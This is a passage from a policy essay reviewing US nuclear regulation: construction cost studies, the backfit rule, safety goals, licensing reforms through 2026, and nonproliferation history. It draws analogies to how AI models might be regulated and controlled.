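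The criticism is somewhat overstated for the 1970s. In 1975 the NRC limited how far owners had to reduce routine releases, requiring them to add equipment only where it lowered the surrounding population's total dose at a cost below $1,000 per person-rem. The requirements that changed the plants most, on emergency cooling, fire protection and quality checks, addressed accidents rather than routine releases. The dose rule therefore probably explains only a small part of the cost increase.

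Nuclear regulators had no reliable way to calculate how likely a meltdown was, so they imagined plausible accidents and required several layers of protection against each. Walker and Wellock credit this approach with preventing a serious release at Three Mile Island, but report that it was a poor guide to whether another expensive safety system would improve safety enough to justify its cost. A regulator of AI models would also start without a reliable way to calculate how likely a serious accident was.

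Loosening a rule was also politically difficult, so the ratchet was not entirely the agency's doing. In 1990 the NRC proposed a policy that would let it exempt materials that exposed nobody to more than 0.001 rem a year. People at public meetings demanded that the commissioners resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC shelved the plan.

### What the cost studies found

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the largest comparison, and covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. It uses the overnight cost, which leaves out interest during construction. In the United States, this cost rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some plants completed after the Three Mile Island accident, in 2010 dollars. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident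 had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

Ted Nordhaus later put the case against regulation more strongly in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. He finds that costs jumped twice, after Calvert Cliffs and after Three Mile Island, rather than rising steadily, and that each jump followed a major revision of the rules. Plants completed under the new rules after Calvert Cliffs cost about 25% more than earlier ones and took more than two years longer. He accepts that wages, materials and a lack of standard designs also raised costs.

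The timing is good evidence that regulation mattered, but it can't show how much. Projects that were already in trouble were more likely to be unfinished in March 1979, so the later group would have looked slow and expensive even without the accident. Construction times and costs also varied widely among plants under the same federal rules. St. Lucie-2 in Florida took just six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

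Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticized the larger study for using overnight costs, which leave out the cost of delay. That cost matters a great deal for a plant that takes ten years to build. They also argued that the French figures were too low, because the official audit behind them had left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and other costs. Costs fell in the modern era in only one of the seven countries, they noted, and that was South Korea, whose figures came from its nuclear utility and were not independently audited. In Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), *Apples and oranges*, the original team replied that its critics had confused different measures, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs. Both sides agree that US costs rose steeply and that new rules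 after Three Mile Island were partly responsible.

Other researchers compared nuclear plants with coal plants, which faced the same inflation and interest rates. NRRI (1980), a research institute for utility regulators, reported that nuclear costs rose nearly 18% a year during the 1970s. Coal plants also became more expensive, but Komanoff wrote in the magazine Multinational Monitor (1986) that a Harvard and MIT team had found nuclear costs rising two to three times faster between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. This suggests that at least half of the increase had causes particular to nuclear plants, including both regulation and the sudden growth in reactor size.

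Komanoff compared completed plants statistically in a 1981 book. He and Cohen agree that regulation raised costs, but disagree about whether the public got anything for the money. In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, Komanoff attributes most of a sixfold rise in real costs to reactors' greater complexity and scope and to closer regulatory surveillance. He regarded the new rules mainly as a response to problems that operating experience had exposed. With more reactors running, each one also had to be safer to keep the total risk from growing.

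The most detailed study, *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), divided the cost of one standard design into 61 accounts and followed them from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase. The database it used lists new rules and the rework they caused among the reasons, but also low morale among workers and designs that reached the site too late, so the 72% is not the share due to regulation, though people sometimes treat it that way.

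Eash-Gates and colleagues then modeled the containment building separately and attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety personnel and checks interfering with work on site. Safety rules also influenced the design and probably the workers' productivity, so the full effect of the rules was likely larger. But the building's direct costs made up only 3–4% of a plant's cost, and most of the increase came after 1987, so the 30% is not an estimate for whole reactors in the 1970s.

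No study here reliably divides the rise in costs among its causes. Cohen estimates that regulation caused nearly all of the increase beyond inflation, while Nordhaus calls its role "very significant" but gives no percentage. The evidence supports the view that regulation was a major cause, and perhaps the largest one after 1979, but not that it was the only one.

### France and South Korea

France's experience suggests that licensing does not inevitably make reactors unaffordable. It built its first large series in the late 1970s and early 1980s, usually taking 65 to 90 months per reactor, and costs within the series rose only modestly. Costs increased with each new and more complex design, so standardization slowed the rise without preventing it.

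In South Korea, by contrast, reactor costs fell. The country's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. Two begun in 1997 cost $1,690 per kilowatt, and later ones cost somewhat more. One state-owned company built the same design repeatedly. There are doubts about who supplied the figures. A scandal in 2012 over the certification of parts also delayed several reactors, and some of the savings may have come from checking too little.

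Both countries required licenses, but each had a single builder with a stable design, which the United States lacked. The regulator therefore had fewer new features to examine and fewer reasons to change its mind halfway through. That makes it hard to say whether steadier rules or steadier designs kept costs down. The comparison is rather discouraging for AI, because a regulator would seldom see the same design twice.

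### Other reasons the boom ended

Some of the apparent rise in cost is due to artificially low early prices. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices to attract customers, and together lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Montgomery and Quirk, in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, link the increases before 1970 to bottlenecks in the industry, which had taken more orders than it could easily fill.

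Utilities had also placed those orders when demand for electricity was doubling about every ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand grew much more slowly. Some companies no longer needed the plants they had started, and others slowed construction to spread out the spending. High inflation also pushed up the interest on their existing debt. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of US cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

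Many construction sites were badly run. Interviews cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools and materials were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews got in each other's way. Several manufacturers sold competing designs, and utilities asked for their own variations, so the next plant a crew built might be quite different from the last. Most utilities could also pass their costs on to customers, which gave them and their suppliers less reason to economize.

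Some of the rules dealt with real defects. The Browns Ferry fire and the accident at Three Mile Island both exposed weaknesses that earlier reviews had missed. Slower reviews may also have made plants safer. Benson (2022), in *Uranium Triangle*, found that a 10% longer review for an operating license was associated with about 4% fewer reportable safety events afterwards. This correlation doesn't show that the reviews caused the improvement or that it was worth the delay, but it is evidence against the claim that the extra scrutiny achieved nothing.

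### The health cost of reactors nobody built

Utilities that gave up on nuclear plants mostly kept burning coal and gas, and the smoke from coal kills people. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, estimated that if reactors had kept getting cheaper and more numerous at the pace of the 1960s, the additional nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide. This upper limit assumes that a few early years of falling prices would have continued for half a century, even though some of those early prices were below cost.

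Economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang estimate that the 1986 explosion of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl caused a decline in nuclear construction that led, through air pollution, to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States (Marginal Revolution, *The Unseen Fallout*, 2024). Qian reports in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023) that the slowdown came mainly from longer construction delays in democracies, especially those with large fossil fuel reserves, and that these countries kept older, less safe reactors running for longer.

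These estimates cover the cost of the reaction to an accident and provide little evidence about the licensing rules of the 1970s. Public fear can lead to stricter rules, so the two are hard to separate completely, but fear can also stop a plant without any change in federal rules. New York's state government kept the Shoreham plant on Long Island from opening by refusing to take part in evacuation planning, although the NRC had granted the plant a low-power license.

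The American part of the estimate also needs caution, because US utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978 and the plants that opened in the 1980s were the last of the earlier orders. Chernobyl may have prevented a revival, but it can't have ended a boom that was already over. But even if the true figure is a small fraction of the estimate, it shows how large the unseen harm from blocking a useful technology can be.

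### Accidents and public support

Some supporters of AI regulation draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history, that strict rules protect the industry as well as the public. They warn that weak oversight makes a "Chernobyl moment" for AI more likely, meaning an accident so bad that the public turns against the technology as a whole.

Polls give this some support. After Three Mile Island, one survey found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new reactors than favored it. In May 1986, just after Chernobyl, 78% were opposed. The Soviet reactor had no containment building, and its operators had switched off safety systems for a test. American engineers explained that their plants were quite different, but this had little effect on public opinion.

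The AEC's conduct also fits the argument. It kept quiet about the failed cooling tests to avoid a delay, and lost far more time and credibility when the results came out. A government that both promotes its AI companies and judges their models could be tempted to keep quiet about bad test results too.

But *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (Scientific American, 2016) argues that accidents only partly explain the industry's decline. US reactor orders had dried up before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, when costs were already rising and demand was weakening. Chernobyl also damaged public opinion, even though no American agency could inspect the reactor. Strict domestic licensing would likewise give AI developers only limited protection against a loss of public support, because the model that causes a disaster might come from a country with weaker rules.

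## Later limits on nuclear regulators

Since the 1980s, Congress and the NRC have tried several ways to stop nuclear rules from tightening without limit. The earliest was meant to curb new demands on plants the regulator had already approved, which had been the most expensive regulatory practice of the 1970s.

### A cost test for new demands

The NRC calls a required change to an approved plant a backfit. A 1970 rule already allowed backfits only if they gave "substantial additional protection," but it did not say how the agency should establish this. *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the result. When NRC staff raised questions while reviewing a utility's application for an operating license, the utility usually installed whatever would satisfy them, because leaving a finished plant idle cost more.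 Nobody analyzed whether the change was worthwhile. Two utilities spent about $100,000 per plant on instruments to measure a chemical that helps control the reaction, and the NRC later decided that the relevant accidents posed no significant risk to the public. A new testing requirement for backup diesel generators made them less reliable.

The NRC rewrote the rule in 1985 to cover new staff interpretations as well as new regulations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, challenged it in the D.C. Circuit. The court struck it down in 1987 because it let the NRC consider cost even when deciding what counts as adequate protection, the minimum that the Atomic Energy Act requires. The NRC revised the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version in 1989 in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, which also describes the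 earlier decision. The 1988 version is substantially the rule in force today.

The current text of eCFR's *Backfitting* requires the NRC to show that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection and that the gain justifies the cost, including the cost of any construction delay. The test does not apply if a plant is breaking existing rules, if the change is necessary for adequate protection, or if the NRC is redefining what protection is adequate. In those cases the agency must document its reasons, but in an emergency it can do so after acting.

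The rule came too late to show whether it could have held down construction costs, since utilities had placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978. Better evidence comes from operating plants after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan. NRC staff wanted some American reactors of a similar design to add filters to their emergency vents. According to a New York Times report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2013), the staff conceded that the filters failed a cost-benefit test but argued that the risk estimates were too uncertain to rely on. The commissioners voted 3–2 to put off the decision, as reported in National Geographic's *U.S. Nuclear Regulators Defer Decision on Vent Filters*.

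In 2019 a three-member majority of the NRC cut large parts of the staff's main post-Fukushima rule because the staff had not properly applied the backfit test, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019). Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the vote followed party lines and that the dissenters wanted plants to use newer data to plan for floods and earthquakes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation, Recklessly Disregarding the Critical Lessons* notes that about two-thirds of American plants had found hazards beyond those they were designed for.

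So the rule restrains the regulator, but it is harder to tell whether the restraint is excessive. The NRC reports that significant events at reactors have fallen to nearly zero and that safety systems activate about a tenth as often as they once did, which suggests that plants could become safer under a cost test. But the agency credits other changes for this, such as resident inspectors at every site, and a good record in ordinary years is little evidence of how plants would fare in a once-in-a-thousand-years flood.

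A law could give AI developers similar protection. Once a regulator had approved a model, it could demand a further safeguard only if the gain in safety justified the cost. The auditors' findings suggest that the test should also cover informal requests, because a developer about to launch is likely to agree to them to avoid a delay. But developers need this protection less than utilities did, since changing a filter on a company's servers is far cheaper than rebuilding part of a reactor. The regulator also couldn't spend months on an analysis if users found a jailbreak that got past the safeguards on biological weapons. It would have to rely on the emergency exception, perhaps so often that the cost test seldom applied. Developers also can't add safeguards to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

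### A number for acceptable risk

In 1986 the NRC adopted two safety goals that define when a plant is safe enough, which a cost test does not do. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

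The NRC put an American's chance of dying in an accident at about 5 in 10,000 a year, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. If two million people lived near reactors that only just met this goal, an average of one a year would die promptly in a reactor accident. For cancer, which kills about 2 in 1,000 people a year, the limit is 2 in a million.

Nobody can check such small risks by counting deaths, so the NRC's staff turned the goals into benchmarks for the plant. One is that a large early release of radioactivity should happen no more than once in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation. A plant at that benchmark meets the first goal if a release would kill fewer than one in twenty of the people nearby, because 1/100,000 × 1/20 is 5 in 10 million. Another is that serious damage to the core should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. American utilities had only 870 reactor-years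 of experience by 1985, and at least one core, at Three Mile Island, had already melted. That is a higher rate than the benchmark allows, although a single accident is weak evidence of the long-run rate.

The goals did less to stop the ratchet than one might expect from the numbers. The policy statement was not a regulation, and it worked mainly through the guidelines for backfit analyses. Owners whose plants easily met the goals still had to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC is now trying to give overall risk limits a larger role. Its draft guidance describes three ways for an applicant to propose limits for its own plant. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs* (2026) supports this approach in a notice published alongside it.

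For AI, a legislature could set a limit on how much a model's release may increase the annual probability of a mass-casualty attack. Officials would then have to admit that they accept some risk, and developers would have a point at which further demands should stop. However, nobody could tell whether a model met the limit.

### Why engineers can estimate a reactor's risk

Engineers calculate the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of a plant's parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that a backup pump fails to start in 5 of every 1,000 tests. If the plant has two such pumps and they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.000025. A pipe break with no working pump would then happen about once in 40 million years.

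The Browns Ferry fire showed that the weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. If one pump failure in twenty has a cause that disables both pumps, the accident becomes more than ten times as likely. Engineers can still correct the estimate, because plants have records of such shared failures from decades of running hundreds of similar pumps, valves and generators.

AI developers have no data equivalent to the failure rates of reactor parts such as pumps. A model has no separate part that holds its knowledge of viruses and fails at a known rate. A developer can measure how often a filter misses dangerous requests in a test, but the filter, unlike a pump, faces attackers who will keep rewording a request until one version gets through and then share the wording with others. Developers also usually replace a model before it has built up a long record.

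Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, made a related argument in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an essay in Time in October 2023. She argued that AI companies liked to compare their technology to nuclear power but did not supply the evidence that nuclear safety engineering demands. A nuclear engineer has to define what a system is for, identify how it could cause harm and show that each kind of harm is sufficiently unlikely. Developers of general-purpose models fail at the first step because they sell the models for almost any use.

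Developers now supply more evidence. In its risk reports, Anthropic uses evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is closer to what Khlaaf wanted. But the reports rely mostly on expert judgment rather than measured failure rates, and Anthropic chose the standard they have to meet.

Nuclear regulation may offer a better precedent in its treatment of sabotage. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Its security rules instead describe an attacking force, with certain weapons and training, that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. An AI rule could likewise require safeguards to withstand, for example, a skilled attacker who works on them full time for a month. Testers could check that without estimating how many such attackers exist, although the testers might be less inventive than real attackers.

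### Approving a design once

In 1989 the NRC adopted Part 52, an alternative to the two-step process that had allowed questions to be reopened late in construction. A manufacturer can have a standard design certified in advance, and a utility can then get a combined license to build and operate a plant of that design at a particular site. Before the plant starts, the NRC checks mainly whether the builder has met the license's criteria.

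The first big test was the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where the NRC issued combined licenses in February 2012 for two new reactors of Westinghouse's AP1000 design. The owners expected them to start in 2016 and 2017 and to cost about $14 billion. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion.

Part 52 worked as intended for licensing, since no late hearing kept a finished reactor idle. The problems were mostly in construction. Work began before the detailed engineering was complete, suppliers delivered prefabricated sections late or with defects, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Regulation played some part. Westinghouse had to redesign the building around the reactor to withstand an airliner crash, which the NRC began to require of new designs in 2009. The license also described the plant in such detail that the owners had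 to request more than a hundred amendments during construction. A fixed approval protects a builder if the regulator changes its mind, but it also slows the builder's own corrections.

The cost of one plant doesn't show what the tenth of the same design would cost, because the savings from standard designs come from repetition. The owners of the only other American AP1000 project, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017. Greenwald (2026) notes in *The Urgency of NRC Reform* that the NRC has since made repetition easier by extending design certifications from 15 years to 40.

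An AI regulator could let approval carry over from one model to similar ones, which would spare developers a full review of every small update. Unlike reactors built from the same drawings, though, two models with nearly the same design may have different hazards, because a few weeks of extra training can give a model a skill that its predecessor lacked. The regulator would have to test for such skills before it could call the models similar, and this testing is much of the work that carrying over approval was supposed to save.

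A rule that the NRC finalized in October 2026 may apply better to AI. It lets companies support a license application with test data from government demonstration reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). They must identify any difference between the tested reactor and their own that could affect safety, and the NRC still makes its own judgment. A similar rule for AI could let a developer reuse the evidence for an earlier model if it listed what had changed.

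### Deadlines and a changed mission

Congress tried to change the regulator's incentives in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The Act required the NRC to revise its mission statement to include licensing efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear technology. This addresses, at least formally, the complaint that the agency is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for approvals. The Act also led the NRC to cut hourly fees for advanced reactor applicants by more than half.

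President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to revise its regulations wholesale. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the agency had to propose the new rules within nine months and finish them within 18 months, by November 23, 2026.

In March 2026, officials said they were on target to meet the executive order's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But by September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) showed the main rules on radiation and reactor licensing delayed until February 2027. The NRC has finished several smaller rules. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for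 Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that contested hearings should now take about a year, or six months in the simplest cases, and will run alongside the technical review instead of after it. In November the agency also narrowed the work of its committee of outside experts to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

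Part 53 is a new licensing route for advanced reactors that companies may choose over the older ones. Congress called for it in 2019, and the NRC finished it in March 2026, more than a year before the legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains that the route depends heavily on the kind of risk calculation described above. It would therefore be especially hard to copy for AI.

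The proposed radiation rule is the most direct attempt to counter the ratchet. It would drop the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable and replace it with precautions that become stricter as doses approach the legal limits. The limits would not change, and they would still rest on the assumption that every dose adds some risk (Nuclear News, *The deadline arrives*, 2026). *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) examines critics' concern that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that "we're just removing the ambiguity" and that the agency was not lowering its standards (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, 2026). He expects little change at existing large reactors, which fits the evidence that the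 dose rule accounts for only a small part of their cost.

Another limit is an expiry date. The requirement to assess aircraft impacts, which complicated the AP1000, will lapse in April 2027 unless the NRC extends it after public comment on its costs and benefits, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026). Someone therefore has to argue for keeping the rule, rather than for repealing it. Expiry dates would suit AI rules well, since a test written for one generation of models may be useless for the next.

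Reviews have become faster. In March 2026 the NRC gave the reactor developer TerraPower a construction permit after 18 months instead of the planned 27. Greenwald credits disciplined project management and clear communication, so the new deadlines may explain only part of the faster review. Nobody has yet completed a plant under the new rules. Changes after approval raised costs more in the 1970s than slow approvals did, so faster permits may save less than their supporters hope.

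### The regulator's independence

Critics fear that the same reforms will leave the NRC unable to refuse an administration that wants more reactors. President Trump wants to quadruple nuclear power production, and in June 2025 he dismissed one of the agency's commissioners. Under another 2025 order, the White House now reviews the NRC's significant rules before publication. These reviews can also slow the agency down. A rule on the use of credit ratings had spent 358 days in review by September 2026, according to a tracker by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* reports that revised procedures cut the resources for safety inspections by about 38% and for security inspections by half.

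Some of the concern comes from people who want more nuclear power. Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, supports most of the reforms but wants only technical experts to write and review the regulations, because public trust and reactor exports depend on a credible regulator. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) prefers narrow adjustments to sweeping change at a time when a surge of applications may be arriving.

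Defenders reply that the NRC must still evaluate safety itself and that applicants must meet the same licensing standards. They can add that cabinet departments have submitted their rules to White House review since 1993, and that voters can hold a president responsible but not a commissioner. The Senate also confirmed two new commissioners with support from both parties in December 2025. These are fair points about the current rules, but they don't settle whether staff would feel free to report an unwelcome finding about a reactor the president wants built. The AEC's silence about its failed cooling tests is a reason to worry that they would not.

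An AI regulator would face this pressure on a much shorter schedule. An 18-month limit is useless for a model that will be outdated in six months, so the deadline would have to be set in weeks. The law would also have to say what happens if the regulator misses it. If the company may then release the model, approval regulation becomes blocking power. If the model stays barred, the deadline has no force unless a court can enforce it within days. An agency short of time can also meet any deadline by refusing the application and inviting the company to apply again.

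## Nuclear proliferation and the copying of AI models

A licensing agency can only control reactors in its own country. Governments also feared proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, and tried to prevent it with a treaty, inspections and export limits. Releasing an AI model is more like proliferation than like operating a reactor, because in both cases the danger comes from other people getting the technology.

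### From reactor fuel to bomb material

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a civilian program can lead to both. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 4% for typical reactor fuel and about 90% for a weapon. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. If a plant keeps all seven, it has to remove about 825 other atoms to reach 4%, but only about 167 more to reach 90%. By the industry's usual measure, a plant that has made reactor fuel has already done roughly three-quarters of the work of making bomb material.

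Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons. It stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Some countries do this to make new fuel. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, notes that enrichment and reprocessing rarely make economic sense for small nuclear programs. A country that runs reactors on imported fuel, and neither enriches uranium nor reprocesses used fuel, has no ready supply of bomb material.

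### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

The United States first tried secrecy. A 1946 law prohibited the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed the opposite policy, Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. It supplied research reactors, trained foreign scientists and declassified much of what it knew about reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote and inspect peaceful uses. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) judges that Atoms for Peace probably accelerated proliferation but also produced many of the controls that exist today.

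The main control is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 promised to negotiate toward disarmament, and all other members promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article 4 guarantees these other members access to peaceful nuclear technology. That can include enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a state can come quite close to building a bomb without breaking the treaty.

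Nuclear inspectors mostly check that no material has gone missing. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month. For plutonium still in used fuel, they aim for three months, because a state would need longer to make a weapon from it.

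This works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well for plants that handle dissolved material. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors can add cameras and more frequent checks, but it is safer to have few such plants.

### India's test and the response

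On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States the heavy water it needed, and India had promised both countries to use them only for peaceful purposes. The agreements dated from 1956, before the IAEA existed, and did not provide for international inspections. India had separated the plutonium in its own reprocessing plant. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because India had never joined it.

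The main nuclear supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, listed items that members would export only under inspection and agreed to be especially cautious about enrichment and reprocessing technology. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further and made American exports conditional on inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. The group did not adopt the same condition until 1992, so for 14 years a buyer that disliked the American terms could look for another seller.

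The United States also gave up commercial reprocessing at home. President Ford suspended his support for it in 1976, and President Carter deferred it indefinitely in 1977, hoping to set an example. France, Britain and Japan continued their own programs. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but reprocessing had become unattractive to investors and the American industry did not revive. American pressure on particular sales achieved more than the example did. Miller counts five countries (Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan) where the United States in the 1970s wholly or partly succeeded in blocking exports of sensitive technology or attaching stricter inspections.

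In 1978, France backed out of a deal to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant, but this blocked only one of the two routes to a bomb. Pakistan was already working on the other, enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. It still needed several years to buy or make the parts and get the machines to work.

### Whether civilian programs spread weapons

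Researchers disagree about how much civilian nuclear technology contributed to proliferation. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons program and to complete it, especially if they faced a security threat. This applied even to help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. Matthew Kroenig, one of several scholars who replied in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), has linked the spread of weapons more narrowly to the sharing of enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

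Miller counted power reactors instead of agreements and found that they had little effect on proliferation. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had power reactors in operation or under construction and never pursued a bomb. Seventeen countries have pursued one since 1954. Only five of them had started a nuclear energy program beforehand, and only Argentina had a power reactor in operation by then. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

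Miller's raw figures partly support Fuhrmann. In an average year between 1954 and 2000, 0.51% of countries with a power reactor running or under construction started a weapons program, compared with 0.20% of other countries. But the higher figure is based on only about four cases. One was Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons program began. Without Iran, the difference is no longer close to statistically significant. After Miller adjusted for income and industrial capacity, countries with energy programs had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that sought weapons, four of the nine with energy programs acquired them, as did three of the eight without.

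These numbers are too small to settle the question, as Miller partly concedes. The two studies also measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began to build a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors, the kind India used. Both studies could be right if research reactors and training spread the ability to make weapons, while a full power program also attracts attention that makes a secret bomb harder to build.

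Miller argues that energy programs make a country easier to watch and punish. A country that buys reactors deals with foreign suppliers and admits inspectors. It could also lose access to the foreign fuel it may rely on, since 31 countries ran power reactors in 2017 but only twelve made fuel for the most common type. Iraq, Israel and North Korea built much of their weapons programs in secret without a working power program. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq and thought one would depend on a foreign reactor, but Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely unnoticed.

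Miller's result suggests that sharing nuclear technology worked tolerably well when suppliers attached conditions and could cut off a customer who broke them, not that the technology was harmless. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center at Harvard, Miller warns that this leverage weakens as the American nuclear industry shrinks. The lesson is to restrict the few steps that yield bomb material and to share reactors, fuel and medical uses fairly freely. Supporters and critics of the nuclear analogy disagree mainly about whether AI has any comparable steps.

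### Fissile material, weights and chips

When somebody copies a model's weights, nothing goes missing, as it would if they took 8 kilograms of plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a fast office connection. Khan's centrifuge designs were just as easy to copy, but Pakistan still had to build a factory to use them. Someone who steals or downloads weights only needs computers to run them on, and can rent those.

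Training a frontier model is much harder to hide or imitate, because it takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Advocates of nuclear-style institutions rely on this bottleneck. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency, but it rejects the idea.

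The advocates can also argue that controls don't have to be perfect. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, gave them up. Even temporary delay was valuable, since a government that has to spend another decade on a bomb may change its mind or fall from power.

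AI Frontiers replies that an export cartel only works if its members control an input that nobody else can get, and that AI has no such input. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, Chinese companies will eventually make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given capability requires. The essay also argues that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so a model slightly behind the best is still very useful. This last point weakens the case for restricting models in general much more than the case for restricting a particular dangerous capability, because a model may well have to reach a certain level of skill before it enables a novice to make a biological weapon.

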